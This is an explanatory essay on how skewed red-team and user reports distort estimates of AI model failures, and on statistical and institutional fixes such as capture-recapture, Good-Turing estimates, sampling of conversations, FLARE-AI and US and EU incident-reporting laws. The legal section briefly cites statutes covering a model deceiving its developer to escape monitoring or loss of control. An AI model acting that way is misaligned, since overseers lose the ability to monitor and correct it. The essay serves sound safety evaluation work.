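Other research suggests that publicity usually does much less. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared reports before and after FDA alerts. For 43 drugs, they could make the same comparison around a date five quarters earlier, when there had been no alert. Reports rose in the short term for 21 drugs after the alert and for 25 after the earlier date. In each comparison, reports rose by at least half for seven drugs.

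This is a useful check on the more dramatic cases, although four of the five researchers worked for a company that analyses the FDA's data and so had an interest in its reliability. The earlier sham dates may also have been a poor comparison, because reports of the side effects in the alerts had often been rising around then, perhaps because a rise in reports is one thing that leads the FDA to issue an alert. Hoffman and colleagues did find clear effects for a few drugs, so their results don't contradict those of McAdams and colleagues.

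FDA officials found a similarly uneven pattern when they removed reports linked to lawsuits from the whole database. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 90% of about 209,000 statistical signals appeared with or without these reports, and about 4% appeared only after they were removed. For metoclopramide, a drug for stomach problems, lawsuits accounted for 65% of nearly 28,000 reports. An AI developer might also find that most of its rankings are sound and a few are badly wrong, but it couldn't identify those few from an overall average.

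### When concentration does no harm

Concentration alone doesn't determine whether the estimate is biased. If the librarian had split her 60 reports evenly, the total would have been 50 of each type and the estimate would have been right, but the effective number of reporters would still have been 2.75. Suppose instead that 100 people each send one report after seeing a popular post about invented books, and 90 of the reports are type A. The effective number is then 100, so a developer that looked only at concentration would trust this group more than the librarian's, even though its estimate is further off.

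A prolific reporter can be better than a crowd at revealing a trend. If the librarian spends the same 135 hours on the same kinds of questions every quarter, and her reports of invented books fall from 54 to 27, the chatbot has probably improved, at least on her questions, because two of the three factors in the formula have stayed constant and so has her skill. A crowd whose members change every month can't provide as steady a comparison, even if it covers more types of failure.

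The right weighting also depends on whose experience the developer wants to estimate. Equal weighting makes sense if the forty others resemble ordinary users. If the developer wants to know what a determined attacker could do, a specialist who spends 150 hours looking for weaknesses may be a better guide than forty people who spend two or three hours each.

Equal weighting can also hide a rare expert's best work. Suppose one of the librarian's six type B reports had instead described a type C failure, in which the chatbot revealed a private person's home address. That report would make up 1% of all reports. If the 41 reporters were weighted equally, it would count for one-sixtieth of one reporter's share, or about 0.04% of the total, and a manager looking at a chart of the most common failures would never see it.

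Relying only on experts can also distort the estimate. In *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia*, a study of hair loss from cancer drugs, reports from consumers and lawyers made the signal for one drug, docetaxel, look much stronger than reports from health professionals did. The professionals' reports may be more reliable, but doctors may also pay less attention to hair loss because they are worried about side effects that could kill. A developer that heard only from security experts might undercount everyday failures for a similar reason.

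### Whether a flaw exists and how common it is

If staff can confirm the home-address report, it is enough on its own to show that the chatbot can reveal a private address, no matter who sent it. For most of its history, red-teaming was mainly used to find out whether a system could fail in a particular way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe how testers have increasingly used it to produce attack success rates as well, and argue that people often draw conclusions from these rates that the evidence can't support.

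A single failure proves that a flaw exists, but it can also be good evidence that the flaw is less common than the developer feared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) analyses tests with 520 prompts. Suppose the developer believes that its model fails on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. It should expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one. If it sees exactly one, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about seven.

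With no failures, the odds would shift by a factor of about 14. Kaur therefore rejects the view that clean test results are nearly worthless. They can be strong evidence about common failures, but they are much weaker evidence about rare ones. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3 towards the lower rate, and a single failure would shift them by a factor of about 1.5 towards the higher one.

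A confirmed report is much stronger evidence that the model is capable of a particular failure. If staff mistakenly confirm 1% of false reports, a confirmation raises the odds that the flaw is real by a factor of about 100. Kaur points out that no clean test result can rule out the failure, since tests easily miss rare ones. But confirming that a flaw exists doesn't establish how important it is, as the disagreement between Anthropic and the US government over Amazon's report on Fable 5 showed.

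Kaur also argues that a failure rate always depends both on the model and on how people test it, what they count as a failure and how they choose their samples. The librarian's rate of one failure every two hours partly reflects her skill. A tester who can break almost every model could prove that each one has a flaw, but those successes would hardly help a developer tell which model is safer.

Drug-safety specialists apply a similar rule. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that reports generally can't show how common a side effect is or which of several drugs is riskiest unless researchers also have good data on how many people took each drug. For the chatbot, the equivalent data would be records of ordinary conversations.

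## Ways to correct a skewed picture

A developer can learn something about the flaws it has missed from the reports it already has, even without records of ordinary conversations. Statisticians do this by measuring overlap, which is how often different people find the same thing. But prolific reporters and people with similar habits also change the overlap, so these methods work worst where reporting is most concentrated.

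### Estimating what two teams missed

Suppose two red teams test the same model separately. One finds 30 flaws and the other finds 20, with 12 in common, so together they know of 38. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 20 imply a total of 50, and 12 are still unknown. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, they mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next catch. The formula is

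estimated total = (first list × second list) / number on both lists

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since Eick and colleagues treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they applied the method to 13 review sessions but could not yet check their estimates because they did not know how many defects the documents contained.

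The method assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. Two teams that use the same methods will find more of the same flaws than this assumption predicts. If they had 18 flaws in common, they would have found 32 of an estimated 33, and the model would look almost fully explored. Teams with different specialties cause the opposite error. A team of programmers and a team of nurses might have only three flaws in common, which would raise the estimated total to 200.

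Even independent teams will underestimate the total if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws and 30 hard ones, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each team will find about 22, with about 14 in common, so the formula gives 35 when the true number is 50. False reports raise the estimate. If one list is complete and correct, but four of the other list's 20 entries are false, the estimate will be 25% too high.

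Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by estimating how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs, in cases where the true number was available. In the main test, where the logging software actually lost records, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data.

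The method failed badly in simulations that broke its assumptions. In one, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that one of them could never record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the result showed no sign of the error.

The main test also depended on a third source that differed in kind from the other two. Two sources recorded the agents' activity, and the same outages affected both. The third recorded what the agents had changed by the end. With the first two alone, the interval would have contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. By the same logic, a developer should compare its red team's list with flaws found in a very different source, such as a sample of real conversations, before it pays for a second, similar red team.

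### Counting the failures reported once

A developer with a single set of reports can count how many types of failure appear in it only once. Suppose 50 reports describe 20 types, of which ten appear once, five appear twice and five appear six times each. If so many types turned up only once, others probably failed to turn up at all. The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this:

chance that the next report is of a new type = types seen once / reports = 10 / 50 = 20%

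A related estimator, Chao1, gives the number of types:

types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 20 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 30

Ten types are therefore still missing, and probably more. Chao1 gives a minimum, as *Knowing when to stop* (2025) explains, so the developer has seen at most two-thirds of the types. That study applied the method to catalogues of Gregorian chant and found that the chance of meeting a new chant did not fall as cataloguers added more. A developer could plot the share of new types among its reports each month, and a flat line would be a warning that testing had a long way to go.

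*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the Good-Turing figure to test whether software is ready for release, treating it as an upper limit on the share of users who will meet a defect that testing missed. In the paper's simulation of a product with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 8.1% after 50 encounters, slightly above the true average of 7.7%. But it is an upper limit only on average. The estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 57% of simulations at that sample size, so a company that relied on one result would often be too optimistic.

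Their method also needs a record of every time a user encounters a defect, but triage usually destroys that record. If staff merge duplicate reports, each of the 20 types in the example appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate rises to 100% and Chao1 is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

Prolific reporters cause the opposite problem. Suppose one person sent the only reports of eight of the ten rare types, then resends each one with a few words changed. Two types now appear once and 13 appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 20% to 3%, and Chao1 falls from 30 to just over 20. The developer would conclude that it had found nearly every type, although the extra reports only repeated earlier ones.

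An AI developer could avoid the distortion caused by a few prolific reporters by counting how many people reported each type of problem. Ecologists use similar data in Chao2, which estimates the number of species from how many separate samples each one appears in. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) includes Chao2 among twelve estimators for fuzzing, a way of testing software with automatically generated inputs. A developer could treat each reporter as one sample, though people who copy each other would still skew the estimate.

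None of these methods reliably measures coverage, the share of a model's real failure types that a set of testers could find and report. If nobody tests in Korean, a flaw that appears only in Korean can't be on any tester's list, and the overlap between English-speaking testers' lists can't reveal it.

### Learning from duplicates

City governments have found a use for the duplicate reports that AI developers tend to merge. The number of reports about fallen trees depends both on how many trees fall and on how readily people report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg found a way to separate the two. The first report establishes that a tree is down. Any further reports before the city inspects it show how quickly people in that area report such things:

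reporting rate = repeat reports / total time from first report to inspection

Suppose residents of two districts each report ten fallen trees, and the city takes ten days to inspect each one. Over the combined 100 days of waiting, people in the first district send 20 repeat reports, or 0.2 a day, which suggests that a fallen tree there is first reported after about five days on average. People in the second district send five repeat reports, which suggests an average of about 20 days. If neighbours clear away any tree that nobody has reported within 20 days, the city will never hear about 2% of the fallen trees in the first district and 37% in the second. The ten reports from the second district therefore suggest that about 16 trees fell there.

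Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied their method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Roots that damage sidewalks or sewers are harder to notice, and went unreported for about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. They left out repeat reports from the same caller so that one persistent resident could not make a neighbourhood look attentive.

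They suggest that the method could also work for software bugs. To use it, an AI developer would have to keep every duplicate, with its date and an anonymous label for the reporter, and recognise when two people have described the same flaw in different words. The flaw would also have to stay the same between reports, and it may not if the developer keeps updating the model. Most importantly, people would have to report independently. The method works for potholes, which strangers pass separately, but not for problems that potential reporters discuss with each other, as they might when a screenshot spreads on social media. It also suits open inboxes better than bounties, because a bounty that pays only the first finder gives nobody a reason to send a duplicate.

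Even under these conditions, the method would answer only part of the developer's question, because it could estimate how many flaws nobody has reported yet but not how often each flaw occurs. Unlike a fallen tree, which is there for everyone who passes, the pharmacy chatbot's dosing error appears only in some conversations. If duplicate reports of the error doubled, the formula couldn't show whether the error had become twice as common or parents had become twice as willing to report it.

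### Recording effort and limiting repeats

Better records, such as the hours reporters spend on each kind of failure, can help more than better formulas. In the earlier example, the retired librarian's 60 reports made invented sources look like 74% of failures instead of 50%. All the reporters together spent 185 hours on invented sources and sent 74 reports, and they spent 65 hours on unit conversions and sent 26. Both rates are 0.4 reports an hour, so a developer that knew the hours would have arrived at the correct figure of 50%.

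| What the developer counts | Estimated share of invented sources |
|---|---|
| Every report | 74% |
| At most ten reports per person, keeping each person's mix | 58% |
| Everyone except the most prolific reporter | 50% |
| Reports per hour of testing | 50% |

Developers can log effort and failed attempts automatically on their own testing platforms. Elsewhere they have to ask testers, who may guess their hours or ignore the question. Complete logs also reveal a tester's methods, which someone who earns a living from bounties may want to keep secret. An expert's hour isn't equivalent to a beginner's, so developers would still need to compare testers of similar skill.

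A limit on how many reports count from each person needs no information about hours. It should apply only to the statistics, because staff still need to read and fix everything. A limit discards good evidence along with repetition, and people can get around it by opening several accounts. Another useful and easy check is to rank the problems again without the most prolific reporter. If the ranking changes, the developer should not use it to set priorities. The developer could also publish the effective number of reporters beside each total, so that readers can see how few people the total depends on.

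### Finding different people

To learn about unreported failures, a developer has to compare its testers with its users and recruit people with the languages, jobs and experiences its current testers lack. It also needs triage staff who can understand the new testers' reports. This costs money, and testers who try to provoke abuse about people like themselves need support, as the Korean study of stereotyping showed.

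*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes letting everyone an AI system affects report problems with it, including people who don't use it. A husband could describe how a chatbot had encouraged his wife's delusions for two weeks, even if no single answer broke a rule. The organisation that collects the reports would look for patterns across them and decide in advance which ones would lead it to act.

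Dai and colleagues' comparison of two American systems shows why the second step matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in those complaints. The national vaccine database exists to detect side effects that people report unusually often. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and discussed it as a risk for patients in general. Later analysis of the database helped show that the extra risk was in younger men. A developer that doesn't record who a failure affects could miss a similar pattern.

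Lawsuits have distorted that database, so inviting everyone to report doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Dai and colleagues accept this and suggest checking a subset of reports to learn who reports and why. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so its benefits are still mostly theoretical.

Rotating testers is a cheaper way to bring in new ideas, but it loses experience and a steady comparison over time. A developer could replace only half the group each round. The testers who stayed would show whether the model had changed, and the newcomers would show what the old group had missed.

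### Checking reports against ordinary use

Random samples of real use are the best check on reports because they don't depend on anyone noticing a failure and deciding to report it. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in New York, combining 9.6 million reports from residents with about one million city inspections. They excluded inspections triggered by complaints, since these would repeat the bias in the complaints. On the city's real data, predictions from both sources had a correlation with inspectors' ratings 5.3 times as high as predictions from reports alone. Combining the sources also worked better than using inspections alone, especially where inspections were scarce, so the biased reports were still useful.

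An AI developer could have reviewers read a random sample of conversations. In the first section's invented figures, 40,000 questions about children's doses led to 400 wrong answers and one accepted report. A random sample of 1,000 of those conversations would contain about ten wrong answers, from which reviewers could estimate a failure rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

The developer would first have to find those conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 is about a child's dose, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. Developers can sort conversations by topic, read more of those on risky subjects, and then give those conversations less weight when calculating an overall rate. Anthropic's Clio system groups similar conversations automatically. Someone still has to recognise a wrong dose, so the developer would need to pay pharmacists as well as general reviewers.

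Privacy is the larger problem, because people tell chatbots about their children's illnesses, their marriages and their crimes. The developer could ask for consent, but people who agree may use the model differently from those who refuse. Removing names offers limited protection, because the rest of a conversation can still identify someone, and removing more might delete details a reviewer needs, such as a child's weight. Another AI model could review the conversations so that no human reads them, but it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. Each safeguard makes the sample slightly less random or the review slightly less accurate, but the result will probably still reflect ordinary use better than reports from a bounty program.

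Random samples reveal little about rare, deliberate attacks. To find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer needs skilled people to try to get that help from it. The developer has good reason to keep this group small, because every extra tester might see dangerous instructions or leak a working jailbreak. It can still reduce its dependence on a few people's habits by dividing a vetted group into teams that don't share methods, bringing in some new specialists each round, and comparing the teams' findings.

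### One report for several companies

FLARE-AI, a free online tool, is meant to let people report a flaw to several organisations with one form. Its creators released a demonstration version in July 2026.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but reporters can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests developers, security agencies and incident databases that should receive it. The reporter chooses which of these to send it to or downloads the file. Longpre and colleagues designed the tool to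 keep no central copy by default, partly because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) says that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from FLARE-AI when it launched. Where delivery works, FLARE-AI mainly sends the same reports to more recipients. It could also attract some new reporters, because it accepts every kind of flaw, allows anonymity and saves people from having to find the right address. But someone who has never heard of a developer's own form is unlikely to have heard of FLARE-AI either. Its creators have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports, and they should also measure whether more people send them.

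Sending reports to more companies can distort estimates of how many flaws are still unknown. If one person sends a report to four companies, all four will list the same flaw. Anyone who later applied capture-recapture to those lists would mistake this for four independent discoveries and conclude that few flaws remained undiscovered. A shared identification number that stays with each report would prevent this mistake.

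Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more ambitious independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it had checked. It would grade every report on the same scale and have outside specialists confirm dangerous answers. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at once, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund the companies support, and release statistics for each model. Their precedent is CERT, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.

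The clearinghouse could widen the set of reporters more than FLARE-AI could. It would give a safe way to report, and possibly a reward, to people who refuse to sign a developer's permanent non-disclosure agreement or whom a bounty program has turned away. However, its identity checks would deter some other people, and it would accept only jailbreak reports, so a parent complaining about a wrong dose would have to go elsewhere.

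Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the published statistics to include the frequency of jailbreaks in each model. These figures would have the same faults as a developer's own counts unless the clearinghouse also published the number of finders and, where possible, the number of attempts.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois and New York generally allow 72 hours, though New York's law doesn't take effect until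 January 2027.

These duties apply to very few failures, and would not cover the pharmacy chatbot's dosing error. In California and Illinois, a critical safety incident is injury or death resulting from theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is the risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control.

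By law, California and Illinois must each provide a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Both states also require developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them. This rule covers any kind of complaint and may help more ordinary users than the state's channel, though it doesn't require the company to act on what they send.

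Outsiders will learn little from individual incident reports. The ones California receives are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may get versions without information that companies call trade secrets. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027. California also protects some employees from retaliation when they report certain dangers, but Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that evaluation providers get no such protection. A law meant to bring in more outside evidence could have covered them.

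Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

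The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety plans and transparency, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not have to look for flaws in the model, so the audit won't add new failure reports. The audit could reveal a narrow pool of testers, because each developer's safety plan must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but a company that relied on the same three outsiders every year could still pass.

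The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, and serious harm to one person's health can be enough. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to the authorities, and Article 55 puts a similar duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Most of this reporting again gives the authorities information the company already has. But the Act also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents. If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk, the pharmacy would have to tell the provider about the poisoned child, which it might otherwise never have reported.
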